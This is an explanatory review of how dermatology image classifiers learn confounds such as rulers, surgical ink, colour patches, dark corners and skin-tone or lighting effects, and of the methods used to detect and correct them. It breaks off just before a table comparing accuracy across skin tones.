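# Finding hidden confounds in medical image classifiers by hand and by machine: artefacts, skin tone and colour in dermatology

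## How a classifier learns something other than the disease

A skin-disease classifier is a program that takes a photograph of skin and returns a diagnosis, or a probability for each of several diagnoses. Developers make one by giving a neural network thousands of photographs with known diagnoses and adjusting the network until its answers match. The diagnoses are the only guidance it gets, so if the photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, also differ from those of harmless moles in some way unrelated to the disease, the network can use that difference instead of signs of the disease. Its answers will still tend to be right as long as new photographs differ in the same way.

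Such a feature is a confound, which means it correlates with the diagnosis in the data but is not a sign of the disease. A confound that a trained model has learned to use is a shortcut. A model's reliance on a feature is how much its output would change if that feature changed and everything else in the image stayed the same.

Routine medical practice produces confounds unintentionally. *CAMEO* (2026), a proposal for fairer skin classifiers, points out that clinicians put rulers mostly beside lesions that look suspicious, so rulers correlate with malignancy. Such imbalances can be extreme. For *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (2021), Nauta, Walsh and colleagues downloaded 21,804 images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive. Coloured calibration patches appeared in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the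 2,506 malignant ones.

Confounds are harder to tell from useful clues when they are facts about the patient. Melanoma is more common on lighter skin, and acne is more common in young people, so a model that ignored skin tone or age might diagnose worse. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) therefore calls the use of a patient attribute a shortcut only if it adds little to performance and affects how fairly the model treats different groups.

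### The photographs and the public collections

Skin classifiers work from two kinds of picture. A clinical photograph comes from an ordinary camera, often a phone held a few inches from the skin. A dermoscopic image comes through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. According to ISIC, the technique removes the reflection from the skin's surface so that deeper structures become visible. The instrument also leaves marks on the picture, such as the black frame (dark corners, or a ring or border around the picture).

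Four public collections recur in the research. ISIC runs the largest archive of dermoscopic images and has held yearly competitions on it since 2016. *The HAM10000 dataset* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes a smaller dermoscopic set from Vienna and Queensland. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fitzpatrick 17k, named after the Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step clinical scale of how skin reacts to sun. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Diverse Dermatology Images, which came from Stanford's clinics.

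| Collection | Images | Kind | Basis of the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC Archive | over 500,000 public | Dermoscopic, plus 3D total-body photography | Mixed; pathology for 26% of the images available in February 2018 |
| HAM10000 | 10,015 | Dermoscopic, seven diagnostic classes | Pathology for 53%; otherwise follow-up, confocal microscopy or expert consensus |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,577 | Clinical, 114 conditions | Labels from two online atlases, with no known biopsy confirmation |
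| Diverse Dermatology Images | 656 | Clinical, benign or malignant | Biopsy for every lesion |

How a dataset was assembled determines which confounds it can contain. HAM10000 merges several sources whose contents differ sharply. One Vienna series came from a single digital system, the MoleMax HD, which the hospital used to monitor patients with many moles. Tschandl and colleagues count 3,954 images from this series, including 24 melanomas (0.6%). Another Vienna database, with different cameras, contributed 3,363 images, including 680 melanomas (20%). The compilers cropped the MoleMax images to a standard size, but any visual trace of the system that survived would be strong evidence of a benign lesion. These counts don't show whether a given network uses such a trace.

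In Fitzpatrick 17k, condition is associated with skin tone. The average skin type ranges from 1.77 for one form of basal cell carcinoma to 4.25 for pityriasis rubra pilaris, a scaly rash, and 25 of the 114 conditions have no examples on the darkest skin type. A dermatologist checked 504 of the images and judged 3.4% of them to be mislabelled.

Daneshjou and colleagues built their set to avoid this kind of association. They matched lesions on the darkest skin (types V and VI, 207 images) with lesions on the lightest (types I and II, 208 images) by diagnosis, age, sex and date, as closely as the records allowed. The drawback is that the set is small and unusual. Doctors seldom biopsy a plainly harmless mole, so the benign lesions in the set are the doubtful ones.

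### Training and scoring

Most groups build a skin classifier by adapting a network that has already learned to sort everyday photographs, usually those in a large collection called ImageNet. Nauta and colleagues did this in a standard way. They shrank each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and fed it to VGG16, a widely used network. Its early layers turn pixels into edges, textures and shapes, and its last layers turn those into a decision. They froze the early layers and trained only the last ones, in ten passes through the data. The network output two probabilities, benign and malignant, that summed to one. Groh and colleagues adapted the same network for Fitzpatrick 17k and trained about 1.1 million of its 135 million adjustable numbers.

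During training, a model is penalised according to the probability *p* it gives to the correct label of each image. The usual penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero for a confident right answer and very large for a confident wrong one. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers to lower the average penalty, which does not depend on whether the model used the lesion to reach its answer. Groh and colleagues, like most developers, also randomly rotated and flipped the pictures and varied their brightness and hue. This makes it harder for a network to depend on an exact tint or position, but it can still recognise an object such as a ruler.

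Researchers then test the model on images not used in training. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the model classifies as malignant, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that it classifies as benign. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen malignant image a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Some studies report balanced accuracy, the average of the share correct in each class, because when nearly all lesions are benign, a model can get high plain accuracy by classifying nearly everything as benign.

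### An invented example: framed melanomas

Suppose a training set has 500 melanomas and 500 benign lesions, and a black frame surrounds 40% of the melanomas (200 images) and 5% of the benign lesions (25 images). These numbers are invented; the next section covers real frames. A framed image is then a melanoma 200 times out of 225, or 89% of the time. Without using any information about the skin, the rule "frame means melanoma, no frame means benign" gets 200 melanomas and 475 benign lesions right. That is 67.5% of all the images, with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 95%. In a clinic that sees as many melanomas as benign lesions, and where frames are equally common in both, the same rule would be right half the time.

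No serious classifier would use that rule alone, so the more realistic danger is a model that combines the frame with valid evidence from the lesion. In the invented data, a frame is eight times as common among melanomas as among benign lesions (40% against 5%). If frames have no further connection with how the lesion looks, the model that minimises the penalty multiplies the odds of melanoma by eight when a frame is present and by 0.63 (60% against 95%) when it is absent. A mole whose own appearance warrants a 20% probability of melanoma therefore gets 67% if it has a frame. A lesion that warrants 60% gets 49% without a frame, and a model that decides at 50% would classify it as benign. These adjustments are correct on average in the training data, but in the clinic with evenly spread frames every one of them is an error, even though most of what the model learned may be sound dermatology.

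### Why the usual test misses it

Researchers usually test a classifier on a random part of the collection that they set aside before training. Nauta and colleagues held back 20% of their images, and Daneshjou and colleagues did the same when they rebuilt a well-known classifier, DeepDerm, from several pooled sources. A random fifth of the invented collection would again have frames on about 40% of its melanomas and 5% of its benign lesions, so the frame rule would score about 67.5% there too and would seem to recognise melanoma.

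*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the general problem with a toy task of telling stars from moons. A program can succeed on this data by using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location (stars and moons tend to appear in different parts of the picture). Testing on images from the same source doesn't reveal which rule the program learned. A standard network trained on the task learned to use location. Shuffling the sizes or locations in the test images would expose a program that relied on them.

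Skin classifiers perform much worse on images from sources they were not trained on. In *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*, networks trained on HAM10000 reached a balanced accuracy of 89.4% on held-out images from the same source and 66.7% on a test set that mixed those with outside images. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the best algorithm in ISIC's 2019 competition fell from 82.0% to 58.8% on data closer to the variety seen in clinics. Daneshjou and colleagues tested three classifiers on the Stanford images and found AUCs of 0.56 to 0.67, compared with 0.88 to 0.94 on the classifiers' original test data.

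Not all of that loss can be put down to shortcuts, so a poor score on new data is a reason to look for a confound but does not identify one. The Stanford set includes uncommon diseases, and when Daneshjou and colleagues left those out, the AUC of one classifier, ModelDerm, rose from 0.65 to 0.74, still well short of its original 0.93. The classifier trained on HAM10000 had been trained only on dermoscopic images but was tested on clinical photographs. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) examines whether a changed mix of diseases explains more of the loss than skin tone does, and reports only a small effect of tone on the same Stanford images.

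Even an outside collection may closely resemble the training data. In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) compared 29 public datasets, totalling 1.1 million images, and found several pairs with nearly the same statistical make-up, such as Fitzpatrick 17k and SkinCAP. A developer who trains on one and tests on the other has in effect repeated the internal test. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed the medical imaging literature up to 2024 and found that most machine learning studies neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it.

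### Present, readable, relied on

Discussions of confounds often confuse three different facts about a feature such as a black frame. The frame can be present in the images. It can also be readable from the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes from the picture and passes to the next. Finally, the model can rely on the frame in the sense defined above, which is the only one of the three that changes a diagnosis.

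Researchers usually use a probe to check whether a feature is readable from a network's activations. They freeze the trained network, collect its activations for many images, and train a small new classifier to predict the feature from those activations alone. A feature has to be readable before a network can use it, but a successful probe does not show that the network uses it, because information from the pixels can reach the activations without being used. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) showed this with chest X-rays in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. A probe predicted patients' self-reported race from a disease-detecting network with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80. The AUC was almost the same (0.77 to 0.79) for a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 for a network with random, untrained weights.

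Brown and colleagues tested whether a dermatology model used age as a shortcut for recognising acne. The model's activations carried a good deal of information about age. A probe could estimate a patient's age from them with an average error of 9.6 years, compared with 7.3 for a network trained to predict age and 13.3 for guessing the same age every time. Acne patients in the data were 18.6 years younger on average than the rest, and the model was markedly worse at recognising acne in older people, so an age shortcut was plausible. The researchers then trained many versions of the model with more or less age information in the activations, and the unfairness did not change systematically with it. This speaks against an age shortcut in their sense, though the weak trend they measured (p = 0.07) leaves some doubt, and a test of unfairness does not directly measure how much the model relies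 on age.

### Attribution maps and concept vectors

One common tool for finding confounds is the attribution map, a heat map that shows how much each pixel contributed to the model's output for one image. A simple method is to cover a small part of the picture with a grey box, run the model again, record how much the probability changes, and repeat this across the whole picture. Other methods work backwards through the network's calculations. If the map highlights a ruler but not the lesion, the model may be relying on the ruler. Nauta and colleagues note that the network was not trained on images with grey boxes, so part of the change in probability may be a response to an unfamiliar kind of picture. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) add in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* that people mostly read these maps one image at a time and assume that humans can see the cue.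 A colour cast, an overall tint from the lighting or camera, is also hard to find this way because it isn't confined to one part of the picture.

A concept vector represents a concept the researcher chooses, such as the presence of a ruler, as a direction in a model's activations. To find it, the researcher collects images with and without rulers, records one layer's activations for both groups, and finds the direction that leads from "no ruler" to "ruler". The researcher then moves an image's activations slightly in that direction and checks whether the predicted probability of melanoma rises, which gives a score for how sensitive the model is to rulers. The method only works if the researcher has already thought of rulers as a possible confound and has labelled examples.

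The score can also mislead, for a reason similar to the one Glocker and colleagues found with probes. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained VGG16 networks on ISIC images after adding an artificial microscope lens to a chosen share of the melanoma images. One network was trained without the lens, so it could not have learned to rely on it. When the researchers examined this network with images containing the lens, its early layers still registered the lens, but its later layers filtered it out. In a network trained with the lens on 40% of melanomas, the signal stayed strong up to the diagnosis.

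The researchers then re-examined the clean network on sets of images in which the lens and melanoma were increasingly correlated. The network stayed the same while the auditing set, the images used to examine a trained model, changed. The probe's score for the lens still rose to 12% of the total importance it gave to all the concepts, and the concept-vector scores stayed high and erratic. Rane and colleagues' own method, which divides the variation in each layer among all the listed concepts and the diagnosis together, kept the lens below 1% in the last two layers.

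## Black frames, rulers, ink and reflections in skin images

The artificial lens in that experiment imitates a mark that dermatoscopes leave on real photographs. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, counted this and other artefacts in the 25,331 images that ISIC released for its 2019 competition. Annotators searched each image for ink and dark edges and outlined any they found by hand. For hair and rulers, a neural network that detects thin lines drew the first outlines, and the annotators corrected any errors.

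They did not break the counts down by diagnosis, so the counts show which artefacts are common but not which are confounds. Rane and colleagues provide some of the missing information by calculating how strongly seven artefacts in the same competition images correlate with each diagnosis. They used labels that one of them, Frederik Pahde, had already made. A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and 1 means each always accompanies the other.

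| Artefact | Images counted by Wegley and colleagues | Images in the labels used by Rane and colleagues | Reported correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners or black frame | 9,187 (36%) | 795 | – |
| Ruler | 3,445 (14%) | 260 | 0.18 with melanoma |
| Surgical ink | 621 (2.5%) | – | – |
| Plaster | – | 184 | – |
| Reflection | – | – | 0.16 with benign keratosis |
| Red colour | – | – | 0.22 with naevus (mole) |

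The two sets of labels differ more than tenfold in how often they mark frames and rulers. Different definitions probably explain the gap for frames, since Wegley and colleagues included faint shadows in the corners and the other label is for a visible microscope lens. Rulers have no such obvious explanation. Either Pahde's labels are incomplete or the line-detecting network found too many rulers. The correlations hold only for the images Pahde labelled.

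A rare artefact can correlate only weakly with a common diagnosis, even if nearly every image containing the artefact has that diagnosis, so these low correlations may still reflect strong associations. For example, if 18% of the images are melanomas, a correlation of 0.18 for an artefact in only 260 images would mean that roughly 85% of those 260 show melanoma.

### Black frames and dark corners

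A dermatoscope's lens is round and a photograph is rectangular, so the corners of the picture can fall outside the lit circle. This leaves a dark frame that ranges from a faint shadow to a solid black ring, depending on the instrument, the camera lens and the lighting. The frame doesn't depend on the lesion, but it can still correlate with a diagnosis because image sources differ in both their instruments and their patients, as the two Vienna series in HAM10000 do.

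In 2021 researchers tested how dark corners in images affect a commercial classifier, Moleanalyzer-Pro. They took images of 233 lesions (60 malignant and 173 benign) without dark corners and digitally added small, medium or large ones. On the original images, the classifier had a sensitivity of 90.0% and a specificity of 96.5%. Small and medium dark corners made little difference. Large ones lowered specificity to 87.9%, increasing the number of benign lesions wrongly flagged as malignant from 6 to 21. Sensitivity rose to 96.7%, but that change could be due to chance.

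The AUC stayed at 0.96, so the classifier still ranked malignant lesions above benign ones as well as before. But large dark corners raised the scores overall, so more benign lesions passed the fixed cut-off of 0.5.

*Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes a similar error in a research network trained on 6,126 images without artefacts and tested on 4,124 images with dark corners. Adding artificial dark corners to the training images improved the results, mainly by reducing false alarms. The researchers conclude that the network had learned to ignore dark corners instead of treating them as melanoma. But a network trained only on the clean images could not have learned from them to associate dark corners with melanoma. Its errors may have occurred because it had never seen a dark corner, not because it had learned a shortcut, though both faults produce the same wrong diagnosis.

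### Surgical ink

Clinicians outline areas of interest on the skin in ink, often purple or blue. They have little reason to mark a mole they intend to leave alone, so ink tends to appear beside lesions they already suspect.

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested the effect of ink. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without marks from a gentian violet surgical pen. They then ran both sets of photographs through a classifier that was approved for medical use in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 images.

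Without ink, the classifier had a sensitivity of 95.7% and a specificity of 84.1%. With ink, sensitivity rose to 100%, as it detected all 23 melanomas instead of 22, but specificity fell to 45.8%. It misclassified 58 of the 107 benign moles as melanoma, up from 17. Both sets showed the same lesions, so differences between patients cannot explain the change. Heat maps also linked the false positives to the blue marks.

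The researchers then cropped the marked photographs to the lesion. Specificity rose to 97.2%, with three false alarms. This was higher than on the photographs that had never had ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It also removed other surroundings and made the lesion larger in the picture, and either could have helped.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink marks were more common on melanomas in the training images, and that the classifier learned this association. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Ink is rare in the ISIC 2019 images, at least.

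### Rulers and scale bars

Rulers, which record a lesion's size, appear mostly beside suspicious lesions. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) reports, as a very rough count, that 13% of the cancerous images in an ISIC dataset and 5% of the benign ones contain some kind of measure. If those rates held in the archive download that Nauta and colleagues used, about a quarter of the ruler images would be malignant, compared with 11% of all the images. The 0.18 correlation for Pahde's labels implies a much stronger link. The association has the same direction in both sources, but its size is uncertain.

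According to the heat maps, the networks in *Interpretations are useful* picked up even the weaker association. Nauta and colleagues found similar cases by accident. When they painted artificial skin over random parts of photographs to check their image-editing method, the predicted probability of malignancy fell by 0.2 or more in a few images where the paint covered ruler markings.

The clearest measurement comes from Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They again used images of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, and digitally added scale bars in six designs from different manufacturers, leaving the rest of each image unchanged. They tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, a classifier trained on more than 150,000 images.

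Without a bar, sensitivity was 87.0% and specificity 87.9%. None of the six bars changed sensitivity significantly. Four reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%; at 0%, the classifier called every benign mole a melanoma. Two of the bars also significantly reduced the AUC, to as low as 0.52, which is close to guessing. These two did more damage than large dark corners because they also made the classifier rank lesions less accurately, which changing the cut-off would not fix.

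The difference between designs matters in practice. A developer who tests one manufacturer's ruler and finds no effect has learned little about the others.

### Old products and newer networks

These three clinical tests are five to seven years old and describe commercial software as it was then. Later work on artefacts has mostly used research networks. In *Comparison of convolutional neural network architectures for robustness against common artefacts*, Katsch, Rinner and Tschandl (2022) pasted artefacts onto dermoscopic images and tested three types of network trained on HAM10000. When every test image had artefacts, the networks' summary scores fell by only 0.011 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. The losses became significant only when at least 40% of the images had artefacts. Performance also fell when the researchers put artefacts only on the training images of selected diagnoses.

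The small losses don't contradict the clinical tests, since a score averaged over several kinds of artefact can hide a large loss from one kind, such as rulers, and the networks and training images were different. The small losses also don't show that newer products are safe, because even the 2026 experiments of Rane and colleagues used VGG16, a network design from 2014. The ISIC Archive includes images from a more recent study of two commercial networks, but it measured how consistently they scored five repeat photographs of the same lesion. It is therefore unclear whether current commercial versions still react to ink and scale bars as their predecessors did.

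### Coloured patches

The coloured patches beside benign lesions go by several names. Nauta and colleagues call them colour calibration charts. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which matches a network's internal units to written descriptions, includes "band-aid", "plaster" and "colorful patch" among its descriptions of irrelevant content in ISIC images. *Using Spatial Logic and Model Checking for Nevus Segmentation* (2020) gives a rule that a program can use to find the patches, whatever their purpose. It defines a patch as a compact blue, red or green area at the border of the image that covers no more than 40% of the image.

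The patches most likely come from a single collection, the ISIC Archive's "Moles in children", which was added in 2015 and has 9,251 images. All its lesions were judged benign by clinical assessment, by a lack of change in repeat photographs, or by both. The 8,973 patched images that Nauta and colleagues found were also all benign, as expected if nearly all of them came from this set. The archive's description does not mention patches, so the link is an inference from the numbers.

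Researchers who study children's moles sometimes put stickers on the skin. In *Mobile Teledermatology is a Valid Method to Estimate Prevalence of Melanocytic Naevi*, Karlsson, Lindelöf and colleagues placed a small sticker with a millimetre scale next to one mole on each child's back as a size reference. The coloured ISIC patches are probably also stickers that staff placed beside a mole for the photograph, rather than plasters over wounds. It is unclear whether they also served to calibrate colour. The 184 plasters in Pahde's labels may be different objects, because the 2019 competition images came from other collections.

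In one test of how much their VGG16 network relied on the patches, Nauta and colleagues removed them from benign images. A second network, trained on patch-free photographs, filled the gaps with realistic skin. The predicted probability of malignancy rose in 99.7% of the images, by 0.27 on average. Specificity on these images fell from 99.9% to 78.8% at a cut-off of 0.4. Painting over random areas of patch-free images had little effect, so the painting itself did not cause these changes.

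Then they cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into 361 malignant ones, leaving out cases where the patch covered part of the lesion. Sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. Filling the same areas with artificial skin caused no such drop, so the drop came from the patches, not from what they covered.

The patched images also raised the network's specificity in ordinary testing, from 53.7% without them to 75.0% on the full test set. The shortcut does not explain all of that difference, because specificity on the patched images was still 78.8% after the researchers removed the patches. Nauta and colleagues suspect that patches tend to appear beside lesions that are easier to recognise as benign, which would make sense if the lesions are children's moles.

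The researchers also retrained the network on images from which they had removed every patch, so it could not learn the shortcut. Its sensitivity still fell from 83.9% to 51.2% when they pasted patches into malignant images. Part of the response in the insertion test therefore seems to be to an unfamiliar object, as with the dark corners. The removal test separates the two networks more clearly. Removing the patch changed the diagnosis of 21.1% of benign images for the original network and 0.6% for the retrained one.

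### Hair and white reflections

Hair belongs to the patient, but in a close-up it can cross the lesion and hide its border or texture. It could correlate with diagnosis because it varies with age, sex and part of the body. In some cases it is a real clue, since many moles present from birth grow hair. Wegley and colleagues produced hair outlines for the ISIC 2019 images but do not report how many of the images contain hair. The outlines are approximate. On HAM10000, their line-detecting network classified 98% of pixels correctly, which is easy when most pixels show no hair. It scored 0.65 on a stricter measure, intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the network's outlines and the correct ones by the total area that either covers.

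White reflections appear where the dermatoscope has failed to suppress the shine of the skin. They correlate with benign keratosis, a harmless and often waxy growth, perhaps because a raised, shiny surface reflects more light. If so, the lesion partly causes the reflection, and the reflection is less clearly a confound than a ruler is.

Reflections are also easy to mistake for signs of disease. The SemanticLens paper lists white reflections and white spots as irrelevant, but white streaks and white scar-like areas as possible signs of melanoma or basal cell carcinoma. A network that responds to small bright areas could be using either kind, and a label such as "white spot" is too vague to show which.

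### Which artefacts mislead classifiers

The coloured patches are the best-documented shortcut, because Nauta and colleagues had the training images, could measure the association in them, and showed that the network's response to removing a patch nearly vanished when they trained it without the patches. There is strong evidence that classifiers rely on ink and scale bars, with large effects on approved products, but there is no count of either in the training images, so the source of that reliance is uncertain. The evidence on dark corners is more modest, since only large ones shifted the commercial classifier's scores.

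Hair and white reflections are known to appear in skin images, and reflections correlate with a diagnosis, but none of these tests added or removed either one. An artefact's frequency is a poor predictor of the harm it can do. Dark corners, which Wegley and colleagues found in more than a third of the ISIC 2019 images, lowered the commercial classifier's specificity by at most 9 percentage points, while ink, found in one image in forty, lowered it by 38.

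## Skin tone, lighting and colour calibration

Researchers can crop out an ink mark, paint over a ruler or paste a coloured patch into another photograph. A colour cast is harder to isolate because it affects the whole image, including the lesion and the surrounding skin.

The colour in an image file has several causes. Melanin and blood determine which wavelengths the skin reflects. The lamp determines how much of each wavelength reaches the skin, the camera's sensor picks up some wavelengths better than others, and the camera's software adjusts brightness and white balance. A brownish pixel could come from brown skin under a white lamp or from pale skin under a dim, yellowish one, and the pixel alone isn't enough to tell which.

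Converting every image to greyscale would remove colour casts, but also evidence of disease. Barata, Celebi and Marques (2015), in *Improving Dermoscopy Image Classification Using Color Constancy*, gave a simple classifier only the amounts of red, green and blue in small patches of each lesion. On 200 images from a single source, it detected 92.5% of the melanomas with a specificity of 75.6%. Differences between hospitals can't explain that result, so much of it probably reflects the colour of the lesions. A good classifier therefore has to respond to the colour of the lesion but not that of the lighting, even though each pixel's red, green and blue values combine the two.

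### Calculating skin tone from pixels

Most public collections of dermoscopic images have no skin tone labels, so researchers estimate skin tone from the pixels around the lesion. They usually calculate the individual typology angle (ITA). They first convert the red, green and blue values into CIELAB, a colour system based on how people perceive differences between colours. In this system L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* is the position between blue (negative) and yellow (positive). The angle in degrees is then

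ITA = (180/π) · arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

A higher angle means lighter skin. If a patch of skin has L* = 70 and b* = 15, the ratio is 20/15 and the angle is 53°, which counts as light. If a darker exposure of the same skin lowers L* to 60 and b* stays the same, the angle falls to 34°, which counts as intermediate. In practice b* would also fall, to about 13, and the angle would be 37°, still intermediate. A yellower lamp that raises b* to 25 while L* stays at 70 similarly lowers the angle, to 39°.

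Researchers often convert the angle into one of the six Fitzpatrick types. Groh and colleagues did this with two sets of cut-offs. An angle of 53° is type 2 and 34° is type 3 under the first set, which they adapted from *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (2019). The same angles are types 1 and 2 under the second set, which they fitted to their own images.

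The two scales also measure different things. The 2019 paper describes the Fitzpatrick type as a dermatologist's subjective judgement of a person's risk of sunburn, and the review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that it was not designed as a general scale of skin tone. Even a perfect measurement of skin colour would sometimes fail to match a person's Fitzpatrick type.

### How much the estimates disagree

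For Fitzpatrick 17k, Groh and colleagues compared the angle with the types that human annotators had assigned. They used simple colour rules to pick out skin pixels and counted a match if the two results were within one type of each other. The adapted cut-offs matched on 53% of the images and the fitted cut-offs on 70%.

Even 70% is unimpressive, because most of the images show light skin. Going by the dataset's own counts, labelling every image type 2 would match on about 69%. The angle does carry some information, though, because with the fitted cut-offs it matched on roughly 80% of the images that annotators had labelled type 5 or 6, and labelling every image type 2 would match on none of those.

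The human labels are uncertain too. Groh and colleagues compared their annotators' labels with a board-certified dermatologist's on 312 images. Across all six skin types, the annotators matched the dermatologist's label about a third of the time and came within one type about 78% of the time.

Different ways of calculating the angle also give different results. In *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification*, Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues (2023) compared several of them on HAM10000, using the same cut-offs for each. The methods differ in which pixels they use. One uses a trained network to outline the healthy skin and takes the median colour there. Another, which Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) proposed in *Detecting Melanoma Fairly*, samples eight small patches near the edges of the picture and keeps the lightest, on the assumption that lesions are darker than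 the surrounding skin.

The outlining method assigned type 2 to most of the images that the patch method had assigned to type 6, the darkest. Part of the disagreement came from how the patch method calculated the angle. In a bluish photograph, b* can drop below zero. For light skin with L* = 70 and b* = −2, the ordinary arctangent gives −84°, far beyond the dark end of the scale. A version of the function that accounts for the signs of both inputs gives 96°. When Kalb and colleagues switched to that version, 21.6% of the images moved from a darker type to the lightest.

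After this correction, both methods classified about 99% of the images as type 3 skin or lighter. Only eight images were classified as darker by both. A dermatologist judged that these eight probably also showed type 3 skin or lighter, and looked darker because the photographs were dark. Kalb and colleagues conclude that HAM10000 presumably contains no dark skin. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei had a similar problem with other ISIC images, where their method found more type 6 skin than they could see, and they suspected dark lighting.

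These disagreements can reverse the result of a fairness test. Kalb and colleagues trained a classifier and grouped the same predictions by each estimate of skin tone. With the outlining method, balanced accuracy fell as skin got darker, from type 1 to type 4. With the corrected patch method it tended to rise, and with the uncorrected patch method it was lowest for the lightest and darkest skin.

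Real photographs don't come with a record of how much melanin the skin contained, so it is hard to tell which estimate is right. Benčević, Šojo and Galić (2025), in *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images*, used 10,000 computer-generated skin images instead, with known melanin and 18 kinds of lighting. They tested how much of the variation in the angle each factor explained:

| Method | Melanin alone | Melanin and lighting |
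|---|---|---|
| Median of healthy skin, with perfect lesion outlines | 50% | 72% |
| Most common skin colour, without outlines | 47% | 68% |
| Lightest patch, after calibration | 39% | 70% |

Benčević and colleagues recommend the first two methods because they are more robust to lighting than the patch method. Even with perfect outlines, though, lighting accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in measured skin tone. A neural network trained on the same kind of generated images identified the Fitzpatrick type much more accurately, with a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 27% to 29% for the angle-based methods. Nobody has yet shown that it would work as well on real photographs.

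A skin tone label calculated from pixels is therefore partly a lighting label. This affects attempts to measure bias and to remove skin tone from a model. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei calculated such labels and trained networks to discard information about them. Some of these networks did better on outside images, but the improvement could have come from discarding information about lighting, and the researchers call for further analysis of its cause.

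### Correcting the colour of the light

The most direct way to calibrate colour is to photograph a chart of known colours with the same camera and lamp used for the skin images, then calculate a conversion from the photographed colours to the known ones. Barata and colleagues note that this requires information about the equipment, which is not available for old collections gathered from many hospitals.

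Colour constancy algorithms estimate the colour of the light from the picture alone. One of the most common is Shades of Gray, which makes a separate estimate for each channel (red, green and blue):

light in a channel = k · (average of Iᵖ over all pixels)^(1/p)

Here I is the value of that channel at a pixel, and k is a constant that scales the three estimates so that their squares add up to 1. With p = 1, the formula takes a plain average. This assumes that the colours in a scene average to grey, so any tint in the average comes from the lamp. Higher values of p give more weight to bright pixels. Barata and colleagues used p = 6 for their main examples.

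The program then multiplies each channel by 1/√3 and divides it by that channel's estimate. Under white light all three estimates equal 1/√3, so the image doesn't change. Across 482 dermoscopic images, the average estimates were 0.647 for red, 0.556 for green and 0.516 for blue. For an image with those values, the correction would reduce red by 11% and increase green by 4% and blue by 12%.

Kalb and colleagues point out that skin is not grey on average, so a method that assumes it is will remove some of the skin's own red along with the lamp's. The correction also does not change exposure, because k fixes the overall size of the estimates and only the balance between the channels can change. It would therefore not fix the darker exposure in the worked example, which moved the same skin from light to intermediate.

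The correction can still help a classifier. Barata and colleagues tested a colour-based classifier on 482 images, half of them showing melanomas, taken with different cameras and lamps at three university hospitals in Italy and Austria. Shades of Gray raised its sensitivity from 71.0% to 79.7% and its specificity from 55.2% to 76.0%. On the 200 images from a single source, sensitivity did not change and specificity rose by less than one percentage point. This suggests that the correction helped by reducing differences between the hospitals' images.

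Barata and colleagues also tried describing colour by hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue. Without correction, this raised the average of sensitivity and specificity from 63.1% to 75.3%, and adding the correction raised it to 77.0%, so most of the improvement did not require estimating the light. These were hand-designed classifiers, so the size of the gains may not carry over to neural networks.

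Developers can also use the lighting estimates to add variation instead of removing it. *Data-Driven Color Augmentation Techniques for Deep Skin Image Analysis* (2017) describes using them to create extra images that train a neural network on lesions under more varied lighting.

Colour correction may help people as well. In *Impact of artificial intelligence based color constancy*, three dermatologists examined dermoscopic images that a neural network had corrected. They rated the corrected images better in quality overall and diagnosed them more accurately, with up to 74.7% correct on a task with six possible diagnoses.

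It is less clear whether correction improves estimates of skin tone. Of the four methods that Kalb and colleagues reviewed, only one, by Li, Cui and colleagues, corrects for lighting before estimating skin tone. It also selects skin pixels differently from the others, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the correction. The shares of lighter and darker skin published for this method add up to 107%, so at least one of them must be wrong.

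### Unequal accuracy across skin tones

The term "skin tone bias" covers two problems that can occur separately. A classifier may use skin tone as evidence for a diagnosis, which makes skin tone a shortcut. Or it may be less accurate on some skin tones without using tone as evidence, for example because its training data included few cases of a disease on dark skin. Conversely, a classifier could use tone as evidence and still have the same AUC for light and dark skin. For example, lowering every melanoma score on dark skin by the same amount would not change the ranking of lesions within each group, so each group's AUC would stay the same.

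The Diverse Dermatology Images measure differences in accuracy. Daneshjou and colleagues compared how the three classifiers did on the lightest skin (types I and II) and the darkest (types V and VI), using the cut-offs from each classifier's original development:

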